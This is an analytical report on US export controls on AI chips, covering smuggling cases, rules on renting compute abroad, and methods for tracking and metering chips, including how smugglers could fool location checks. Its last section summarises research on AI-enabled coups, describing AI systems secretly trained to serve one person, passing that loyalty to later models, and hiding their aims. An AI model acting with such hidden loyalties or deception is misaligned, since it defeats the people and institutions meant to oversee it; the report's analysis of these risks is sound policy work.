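
According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had found about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 are grounds for suspicion, but not proof that the chips went to China. US authorities have investigated Megaspeed for more than two years. *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, in The Korea Times, reported that Singapore and the United States jointly inspected the company's premises in 2025 and questioned a former executive, but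 that Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The US government added the company to a trade blacklist only in November 2026.

For years Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. He once said that a full Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. But Reuters notes that smugglers send servers through intermediary companies in other countries, so the weight of a rack does little to stop them. Nvidia's supporters reply that the company may have had no verified evidence of diversion and cannot follow every product after the sale. Nvidia has since promised to hire three compliance and security officers, to continue checking customers' sites after delivery, and to require some foreign data centres to use a tool that verifies where their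 chips are.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia and send its data there over the internet, so it could train a model without importing any chips.

American law was unclear about renting computing time on advanced chips to Chinese companies. BIS's 2023 rule required a licence to send the chips to another country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold their computing time. BIS had also advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to train models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a forbidden military use. The warning was narrower than a ban, and in May 2026 the Carnegie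 Endowment (2026) still described such rentals as perfectly legal, even inside the United States.

The market grew quickly. Large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers had reserved much of it for terms of five to seven years. In Johor, the main Malaysian hub, Chinese technology companies leased about 65% of data-centre capacity.

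ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provided about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. The estimate is uncertain, because ChinaTalk had put the share at more than a third seven months earlier and lowered it after changing its model. For compute suitable for training the most advanced models, the report puts the rented share at a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100s. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese companies had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. The companies could have obtained those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

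Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents excludes rented chips, which remain outside China. Smuggled and rented chips should therefore be counted separately, on top of the chips China makes and lawfully imports.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and brought rented computing under the licence system.

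An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to restricted companies. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip speed in the US export rules. Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sites that share their computing over a network count as one, so an operator cannot escape the limit by dividing a cluster between two buildings.

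The word "knows" could have let sellers escape the rule by not asking questions, but the rule obliges exporters to obtain details of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls its customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS will presume that the exporter knew if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information. That gives exporters a reason to investigate cases like Company-1 before delivery. The rule also covers indirect use, such as a Singaporean firm renting chips to train a model for a Chinese firm.

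A data centre needs its own licence if it starts supplying restricted companies above the threshold after it has received the chips. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The rule therefore covers chips that have already left the United States, which earlier supply controls handled poorly. But BIS cannot switch off a server in Johor, and its main threat is to refuse the operator more chips. That threat should matter much more to a cloud company that must keep buying new hardware to compete than to one that is content with what it has.

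The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales each month. Each report must include the product, the quantity, the destination and the parties' parent companies (National Law Review, 2026). Under this rule, a company like Megaspeed would have needed a licence from American officials before each delivery.

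The controls still have gaps. BIS does not require a licence for computing used only by "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or posts to show to customers. The same chips could train a language model, so the exemption depends on accurate records of how they are used. ChinaTalk points out that the rule doesn't cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, though it expects officials to clarify this.

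BIS's legal authority over remote access is also uncertain. It had supported a bill in Congress to grant that authority, which suggests that it once thought it needed a new law. It now says that its 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats as retroactive regulation. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now reads the 2023 rule as applying where a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's compute. Yet in guidance the previous May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had told genuine data-centre operators that they need not stop using their chips if they were otherwise compliant. A company that relied on that guidance would have a reasonable complaint if BIS tried to punish it.

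Enforcement may be the harder problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, but the Commerce Department has to apply it. ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will. Huang had stepped down from Nvidia that month amid allegations about diverted chips, and a week after the rule appeared, Trump had persuaded Nvidia's board to reinstate him. BIS expects about a hundred extra licence applications a year but has not stated its criteria for approving or refusing them.

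### What the threshold allows

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100s for the limit. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days, that many chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about an eighth of the estimate for GPT-4 and less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. The limit is therefore low enough to keep frontier training out of an unlicensed data centre.

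The limit of 12 million TPP is less strict for weaker models and for models that already exist. At the same speed, 750 H100s could match the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-V3.2 in about 160 days. They could also hold around 40 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. As efficiency improves, a fixed limit will allow more each year.

A customer might also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. No operator would exceed the threshold unless BIS treated the sites as linked, which it might do if the customer connected them for a single training run. Copies of a finished model don't need to be connected to each other, so a customer could easily split the order and still run a model on a large scale.

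### The gap, and the push to Chinese production

The controls appear to have held China back. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's, China held around 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting rented chips. That is a small share for the country with the strongest competitors to the American AI companies. Licence applications also suggest a shortage, since applicants asked to send 3.4 million chips to China in six months, when the country had fewer than two million H100-equivalents in total. Some companies may have asked for more than they wanted because they expected BIS to cut the number, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

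Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so smuggling eased the shortage without ending it. A buyer who pays double gets half as many chips for the same money.

The shortage hardly affects someone who needs only enough chips to run one copy of a model. A copy of Kimi K3 fits on 18 H100s, and the *Wall Street Journal* found many Chinese sellers handling dozens of chips a month.

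Many of the open-weight models that trail the best closed models by only months are Chinese, so having less compute has not put Chinese models years behind. ChinaTalk's headline estimate, which depends on enforcement, is that the new rule would add about six months to the American lead. Even if the rule is enforced, the controls would only delay a dangerous ability from reaching China.

Critics say that the controls cause this delay but also help Chinese chipmakers. Huang argues that sales would keep China dependent on American technology, whereas bans protect his Chinese rivals from competition and force them to innovate. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, made a similar case for selling the H200. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the idea that such sales would keep China dependent "a delusion", arguing that China will build its own industry whatever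 the United States sells it. James Mulvenon, an expert on the Chinese military, also thinks that China does not intend to depend on Nvidia in the long term.

China's treatment of the H20 supports Baker and Mulvenon. When the United States allowed sales of the chip again in July 2025, China restricted imports, which a government content to depend on American chips would have been unlikely to do. This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because almost three years of American controls may have already hardened China's policy. The controls probably sped up a programme that China would have pursued anyway, but nobody has shown by how much.

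So far that programme has depended heavily on foreign parts. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argued in a letter that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected its next chip to be worse because it would rely on Chinese factories alone, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. The claim supports his case for tighter controls, but it fits what is known about Huawei's use of imported memory and TSMC processors. The November rule also makes it harder for chip designers to get advanced chips made abroad based on their own assurances.

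Estimates of Chinese output differ widely. In July 2025 Moolenaar expected Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, to make 200,000 Ascend 910B processors that year, assuming production stayed at its 2024 level. A later estimate for Huawei by You, Somala and Edelman was 530,000 H100-equivalents, which is much more computing power, since a 910B is slower than an H100. Even the higher figure is about 25% of what Broadcom alone shipped for Google in one quarter of 2026.

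A ban on finished chips gives Chinese customers a reason to buy domestic ones, but Chinese factories struggle to make good chips in large numbers without ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, which are also restricted. If the United States kept the chip ban but allowed the machines to be sold to China, it would be helping a rival industry meet the demand that the ban created.

A successful Chinese industry would also weaken the chokepoint for other buyers, because Huawei could sell to customers the United States had refused. BIS tried to discourage such sales in May 2025 by warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq. The warning may deter a bank or cloud company that does business in the United States, but it gives a Chinese AI laboratory little reason to stop using the chips.

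## What would closer monitoring of chips and data centres add?

Export officials approve a destination for a chip, but after delivery they rely mostly on the owner's word that it is still there. Nobody has publicly accounted for the roughly 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites. The Korea Times reported that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that Megaspeed's chips had gone to other countries and never entered Singapore, where the company is based.

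Closer monitoring could show where a chip is, who uses it, how much it computes and what it computes. Each is harder to establish than the one before. An inspector can find a chip by walking into the building, but learning what it computed last month requires records that the owner may not want to share.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposed methods and rated how close each is to use. "Currently deployable" methods exist as production systems or working prototypes. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no basic research. Methods that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. Ansari based the ratings on published proposals and did not build or test anything.

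| What it would show or do | Method | Ansari's rating | New chips needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a chip is | Physical inspection | Currently deployable | No |
| Where a chip is | Timing its replies, using software | Near-term | No, for the H100 and later |
| Who has it or uses it | Chip registry, customer checks | Near-term | No |
| How much it computes | Billing records, power use | Currently deployable, for rough figures | No |
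| How much it computes | A tamper-resistant meter on the chip | Requires R&D | Yes |
| What it computes | Recognising AI training from patterns of activity | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates | No |
| What it computes | Proof of how a developer trained a model | Requires R&D | Perhaps only new firmware |
| Stop the chip working | Off-switch or expiring licence | Requires R&D | Yes, for strong versions |

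Most of these methods would strengthen the fourth link of the check, the signs left behind when someone acquires or uses an input. Only the off-switch would itself be a response.

### Locating a chip from the delay of its reply

No signal can travel faster than light, so the time a chip takes to reply to a message limits how far away it can be. A location check works like this:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
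2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The calculation is:

maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

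Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds and processing time is negligible, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much nearer, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay. Replies to several servers narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

Someone who has moved a chip can add delay but can't remove it, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one proves little. They could cheat slightly by sending the signal by radio, which travels at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would treat a 10-millisecond reply as showing only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

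How useful that is depends on geography. Singapore is roughly 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a reply to a Singapore server within 13 milliseconds would rule out China even if the signal went by radio. A chip in Johor, just across the strait, could easily reply that fast. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about one millisecond to rule out China, and the chip might take longer than that to produce the signature. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses Japan and China as a case study of telling two neighbouring countries apart.

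Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, which is less than the price of 30 H100s. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared this method with physical inspection. According to a summary on CSET's *export controls* topic page, they found timed replies more cost-effective and concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections.

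### What silence means

A chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the method shows little before installation, while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. This is a serious gap because smugglers often divert chips at this stage. If the Supermicro servers never went online on their alleged journey to China, timed replies could not have tracked them.

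Officials could still learn something from chips that never reply, but silence has many innocent causes, such as repairs, power cuts and network faults. If 1% of honestly used chips were silent at any moment, a company with 136,000 chips would have about 1,400 silent ones. In that case 50,000 silent chips would stand out immediately, while one missing chip from a customer with 50 would not. Location checks should therefore be much better at exposing a large diversion than at exposing the small Chinese dealers who handle dozens of chips a month. Even a large diversion will go unpunished unless someone investigates the silent chips.

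IAPS suggests using timed replies as a first alarm, then sending inspectors or asking for a live video tour when something looks wrong. A video tour is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, including with AI-generated footage.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a more determined smuggler with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key. An ordinary computer in Johor could then sign replies on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen, and the timing of the replies would suggest that the chip was in Johor. They propose identifying each chip instead by small differences in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. Their method identified chips correctly up to 100% of the time in small tests, but nobody yet knows whether it would work across millions of chips or against someone trying to fool it.

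### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal for tracking exported chips is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 (AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). By November, the Senate had added it and two other bills on chips for China to its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include all three in the final package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

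The most detailed public wording is in a June amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). The final wording may differ, though Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little. The amendment would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Timed replies would qualify, as would periodic site audits or periodic statements from a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for. The department could therefore carry out what people call a tracking law without electronically tracking every chip.

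If the act became law in December 2026 on those terms, the department would have to report on its choice of methods by about July 2027, propose rules by September and have them in force by December. It would have until December 2028 to assess stronger methods and up to two more years to require them, so they might not arrive until the end of 2030.

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) calls these deadlines far too long and notes that an earlier version allowed 180 days for the first step instead of a year. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but one of the objections is clearly right. If the department chose inspections as the mechanism, the bill would require them to be "periodic" but not unannounced, so an owner who knew the date could bring chips back for the day. Rehman also objects that the bill allows the department to keep a record of where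 exported chips are and who uses them, but does not require it.

The June text is also weaker than the March version on reporting. The March version said that the final rule must require reports to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of the hands of prohibited users. The June text makes this optional, saying that the rule "may include" such a requirement. Without it, a seller could notice that thousands of chips had stopped responding and have no specific duty under the rule to tell anyone.

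The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that enforcing the act would require the equivalent of ten full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. It also projects that "very few" additional people and companies would face penalties. Ten people could write rules and read reports, but they could not visit many data centres that fail to report, so sellers or existing officials would have to do most of the follow-up.

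Critics also attack the bill from the other side. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking does not fit the way companies build, install and move chips. This fairly describes the months before installation but is a weaker objection to checks on working data centres. Nvidia has also campaigned against "backdoors" and "kill switches", which could let a hacker or a government into a customer's hardware.

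The bill's supporters are right that it does not call for a kill switch, and a chip can reply to a timing message without giving anyone control of it. But their claim in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms" overstates what the text does. The relevant clause only prevents anyone from reading the act as an instruction to require a kill switch, and a neighbouring clause leaves the government's other enforcement powers intact.

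The act would also leave two large gaps. Its requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, so officials would learn nothing from it about how the largest American owners use their chips. It would also do little about chips that Chinese companies design themselves. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, repeats an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Tracking Nvidia's exports would not have revealed those orders.

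### Nvidia's own tool

The chip industry had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software already covered more than 100,000 processors, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. Even if each processor counts as three H100-equivalents, 100,000 of them would be about 2% of the world's stock at the start of the year.

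An earlier news report, *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, described software that customers install themselves. The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services do. Nvidia planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips.

The tool's existence badly weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but the tool has been shown to work only when customers cooperate. It has not been shown to catch a customer who removes the software or steals a key. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* pointed out that Nvidia has not said what it would do to a customer who refuses. The requirement also leaves out foreign buyers that are not neoclouds, which gives a dishonest buyer a reason to claim not to be one. And Nvidia, which earns money from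 each sale, would be the first to see a suspicious signal. BIS can use the tool to audit locations, but it would learn more if it received the alerts itself.

### Keeping a register of chips

Finding a chip does not show who owns it or whether others are missing. A registry would give every advanced chip an identity when it leaves the factory and record each sale, move and scrapping. Officials could then do for chips something like the accounting that inspectors do for uranium:

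unaccounted-for chips = chips made − chips found at declared sites − chips confirmed destroyed

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in a processing plant because they can be counted one by one, which leaves no measurement error that could hide a theft. The weak point is that a dishonest owner could declare working chips broken and sell them. Inspectors would have to watch the chips being scrapped, or at least check a random sample.

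Ansari rates chip registries as a near-term measure. Fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, so chips would enter a registry from only a few places. However, an American registry would probably not cover Chinese factories or the chips they make for Huawei.

A registry also needs to identify chips in a way that smugglers can't remove. In the Texas smuggling case, the ring allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, The Korea Times reported. A digital identity inside the chip would remain after relabelling. It would also expose an owner who borrowed chips from another site for an inspection, because the borrowed chips' identities would not match the list.

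Some of this work can begin without new technology, because customs records can already reveal suspicious trade. If a country imports far more AI servers than its data centres could use, some are probably going elsewhere. This analysis might have drawn attention to a buyer like Company-1, which allegedly had nowhere to put its servers.

Rented chips need a different record because renters don't appear in the registry as owners. Even with the customer checks in the November 2026 rule, a customer can divide the work among several operators. Ansari describes a proposal for each operator to count the chip-hours a customer uses, without looking at the customer's data, and to give a warning when the total approaches a limit. A customer renting 700 chips for 100 days uses about 1.7 million chip-hours. If ten operators each supply that amount, none of them sees the total of about 17 million, so the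 counts help only if someone adds them together. Adding them together is harder politically than technically, because operators would have to share customer information with competitors or a regulator.

### Measuring how much a chip computes, and what

Location checks and registries do little about misuse by an insider who holds chips lawfully, because the chips are where they should be. Detecting this misuse requires measuring what the chips do.

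Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power and network traffic to bill customers. But rules that depend on these quantities mostly rely on what companies choose to report. Ansari finds that neither the EU's AI Act nor the American and British arrangements has an independent technical way to check a developer's figure for training compute. A data centre's electricity meter provides a rough check. An operator whose site draws 41 megawatts cannot plausibly claim to have run only a few hundred chips, although climate models and other scientific computing also use a lot of power.

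A meter inside the chip would be more exact. Ansari describes three designs. The cheapest would use counters that the H100 already has for finding faults, but the owner can reach them through the chip's firmware and might alter them. Another would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip computes. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The third would put a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip. The processor would erase its secrets if someone broke in. This design would be easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

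Even an exact count of operations does not show their purpose. Researchers have built software to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and processor activity, and it was right 95% of the time across ten types of model. The operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested how well the software works when someone disguises training as other work.

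A developer could make a particular training run checkable by saving copies of the model at regular intervals and recording the order of the training data. An inspector would then repeat the training between two of the copies and see whether the result matched the later one. The chips' firmware could also store a fingerprint of the model from time to time, which an inspector could compare with the training history the developer declared.

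Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a developer used a fraction f of its chips for an undeclared run, and inspectors checked n chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of them would be

1 − (1 − f)^n

With f at 1%, checking 300 chips gives about a 95% chance of detection, even at a site with many thousands of chips. This helps inspectors a great deal, but only if the records are trustworthy and the list of chips they choose from is complete. Developers also fear that inspectors would copy their models, so one proposal is to repeat the training on a neutral computer that both sides trust. Ansari rates all of this as requiring R&D.

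These methods are better suited to monitoring how models are trained than how they are used. A copy of Kimi K3 running on 18 chips performs much the same kind of calculation whether it is answering a student or planning a computer attack. Someone has to read the text to tell the difference. A company that rents out a model can do this, but the owner of a downloaded copy can prevent others from doing so.

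### Chips that need permission to run

Some proposals go beyond observation and would make the chip itself enforce a limit. Under "offline licensing", a chip would need its digital permission renewed periodically, or it would slow to about 1% of its normal speed. Other designs would stop the chip completely, or require several governments to approve a large training run before it could start.

Today, supply controls cannot restrain a buyer who already has enough chips. If chips needed a licence that expired regularly, that buyer would still depend on renewals, which others could refuse after the sale. This is the only proposal here that would directly restore the supplier's power to refuse an insider. It would also give whoever issues the licences a power that they could abuse.

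No such system is ready. Ansari rates the off-switch as requiring R&D, and rates approval by several governments as speculative. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated a gentler version of the off-switch that slows AI work by up to 80% by restricting the chip's access to its memory. They tested it only on a software model of an older Nvidia chip.

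Another idea is to limit how fast chips can exchange data with chips outside a small approved group, so that nobody could assemble enough of them to train a leading model. Training methods that exchange data rarely, such as DiLoCo, make this limit less useful each year. It also would not restrict running separate copies of a finished model.

Ansari argues that monitoring hardware does not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the seals that IAEA inspectors put on containers. That seems a sensible standard for a meter, since inspectors can respond when they find such evidence. It is less reassuring for an off-switch, because someone who disables one and gets what they need within weeks may not care that an inspector will notice later.

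### Looking for undeclared data centres

All these methods work only if inspectors know where to look or a chip can send a signal. A government or company planning a secret training run would keep the site off every list.

Satellite photographs can show large buildings, cooling equipment, power lines and construction work. Epoch AI uses such images and public permits to estimate the size of known data centres. But the owners of those sites are not trying to hide them, so Epoch AI's success is weak evidence of how easily someone could find a site underground or inside a steelworks. Infrared images can reveal waste heat, which is hard to avoid because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Many factories give off heat too, though. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other computing for AI training.

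If inspectors reliably found every undeclared site above 10 megawatts but missed every smaller one, a site just below the limit could hold about 7,000 H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each. In 100 days these chips could perform 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4 and a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4. In a year they could perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Newer chips perform more computation for the same power, so the capacity of a hidden site would rise over time unless detection improved.

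The 10-megawatt limit is an assumption, and the real figure would depend on the country, the disguise and the inspectors' effort. But the calculation suggests that remote detection can make a run at the frontier very difficult to hide, even if it does not prevent one that would have been at the frontier a few years earlier.

### Could countries check each other?

Monitoring matters most if rival states want to limit AI development but do not trust each other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, examined several possible agreements under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. It concluded that countries could probably verify many of them without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some, but others would require major investment in new equipment.

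Ansari sounds less hopeful, finding that the methods most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. This difference in outlook depends partly on what the treaty forbids. If it allows data centres to operate but bans certain training runs, inspectors must learn what the chips are computing. If it requires a site to shut down, they only have to confirm that it is off, which is much easier because an idle data centre uses very little electricity and gives off very little heat.

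Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis studied in 2025 what a coordinated halt to dangerous AI development would require. By Ansari's account, they considered regular data-centre inspections and monitoring for new chip factories technically ready, but mechanisms built into chips far from ready. Satellite images and electricity records could also confirm that existing factories had closed. Monitoring of a halt could therefore begin with inspectors, cameras and electricity meters, much as nuclear inspection did.

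However, a complete halt to AI computing would be extremely costly, so governments would be more likely to stop new training while letting hospitals and businesses keep using existing models. Inspectors would then face the harder problem of distinguishing training from use inside working data centres. They would also have to find undeclared chips. A state could accept every inspection of its declared sites and still keep a secret stock, much as Iraq hid nuclear work from inspectors in the 1980s.

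The more ambitious hardware would take years. Ansari quotes an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, followed by four more years before enough chips have them. If work began in earnest at the end of 2026, enough chips would have the controls between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari worries that chip manufacturing may have spread to more companies and countries by then, leaving fewer opportunities to insist on the new features.

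### Chips already sold

A monitoring feature that requires new chips doesn't cover the chips people already own. How much this matters depends on whether one measures the number of chips without the feature or their share of all chips.

Suppose a rule put a reliable meter in every AI chip made from January 2027. The world had 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If that stock grows 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, it would reach 39 million by the time the rule began. Suppose also that owners retire 10% of those older chips each year.

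| Years after the rule | Total stock (million H100-equivalents) | Old stock without meters | Share without meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 39 million | 100% |
| 1 | 101 | 35 million | 35% |
| 2 | 264 | 32 million | 12% |
| 3 | 685 | 28 million | 4% |

The share of chips without meters falls quickly because new production soon far exceeds the old stock. That would help anyone monitoring frontier developers, who need the newest chips in large numbers. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, 22% of the stock would still lack meters after three years.

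The number of old chips hardly falls, regardless of how fast new ones arrive. After three years, the 28 million H100-equivalents without meters would be nearly a thousand times the 29,000 needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Even if owners retired 30% of the old chips each year, about 13 million would remain. Owners may also sell retired chips to smaller companies instead of destroying them, and the second-hand market is a natural place to look for hardware without a meter.

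Methods that need no new hardware can work on part of this stock. Timed replies could work on the H100 and later chips if owners installed the software, and inspectors can count chips of any age. Five companies own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, so a registry could cover most of the old stock by starting with their data centres. In this example, the remaining 30% would be about 12 million H100-equivalents, spread among owners who are harder to find and have less reason to cooperate.

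## Do weapons and factories still limit someone who commands advanced AI?

A company or government with a large stock of AI chips already has one of the physical inputs for seizing power. It may still need soldiers, weapons and factories, which are hard to gather in secret. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could weaken this limit, because machines could replace the people rulers have always depended on.

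### Rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line did dismiss the prosecutor, but the refusals caused a public outcry that badly weakened Nixon. An AI system trained to obey the president would have carried out the order at once, with no resignations.

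Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this check. A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him, and that model could pass the same loyalty on to the models it helps design. A few people could keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

Davidson and colleagues' argument concerns AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design and can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. No system was close to this when their report appeared in April 2025. They do not estimate how many leaders would try to seize power. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues concede that this deception is still basic and easy to discover.

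### What each route still requires

The need for new weapons or factories differs greatly between the routes to power that Davidson and colleagues consider.

| Route | Does it require new weapons or factories? | What the person needs instead, or as well |
|---|---|---|
| Commanding an automated army | No, the state has already bought the machines | Machines that obey one person, openly or secretly |
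| Hacking military machines | No, the state has already bought the machines | Far better cyber abilities than the defenders have |
| Taking control gradually through lawful office | No, mainly computing | AI officials who don't refuse, and weak courts and legislators |
| Building a private force | Yes | Time to finish before anyone intervenes |

If an army has replaced many of its soldiers with machines, the person who commands them could attempt a coup without buying anything. The danger would lie in the software that determines whose orders the machines follow. An inspector could find exactly as many drones as the legislature paid for, but counting them can't reveal whose orders they follow. Suppliers could eventually refuse to replace the fuel, ammunition and spare parts that a usurper's army uses up, but coups often succeed or fail within a day or two, which gives suppliers little time.

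A hacker would have to disable or seize many machines at once. Davidson and colleagues think this could become possible if one company's AI designed most of the machines and reused the same software, since a few flaws would then expose most of them. That is speculative, and an army could reduce the risk by using varied designs and keeping some machines off its networks. But the attacker would need skill and computing power, and hardly any other physical input.

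A head of government who takes control gradually doesn't need an automated army. Governments often have legal powers that they use sparingly because they lack staff. With enough AI officials, a leader could watch far more people and prosecute opponents for offences that the state usually ignores.

The AI officials would need chips, but estimates of how many differ enormously. Davidson and colleagues cite a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second for the human brain. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. If replacing one official took 10^15 operations a second, replacing two million would take 5 million H100s, about as much hardware as Google had at the start of 2026. At the low end of the range it would take 50,000, and at the high end 500 million. Hardware might therefore prevent a leader from replacing a whole civil service for some years. It would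 be a much weaker obstacle to someone who wanted only to fill the few hundred posts whose holders might refuse an unlawful order.

Only the private force clearly requires new production that outsiders could see. Davidson and colleagues agree that building a significant force today takes many people a long time, which makes it visible. But they think AI could design weapons much faster and run factories without workers who might warn the authorities.

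### Could suppliers stop a private drone force?

Small drones are a good test of this limit because they are cheap and have become central to the war in Ukraine. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces credits them with more than 90% of Russian battlefield losses, according to Kyiv Post.

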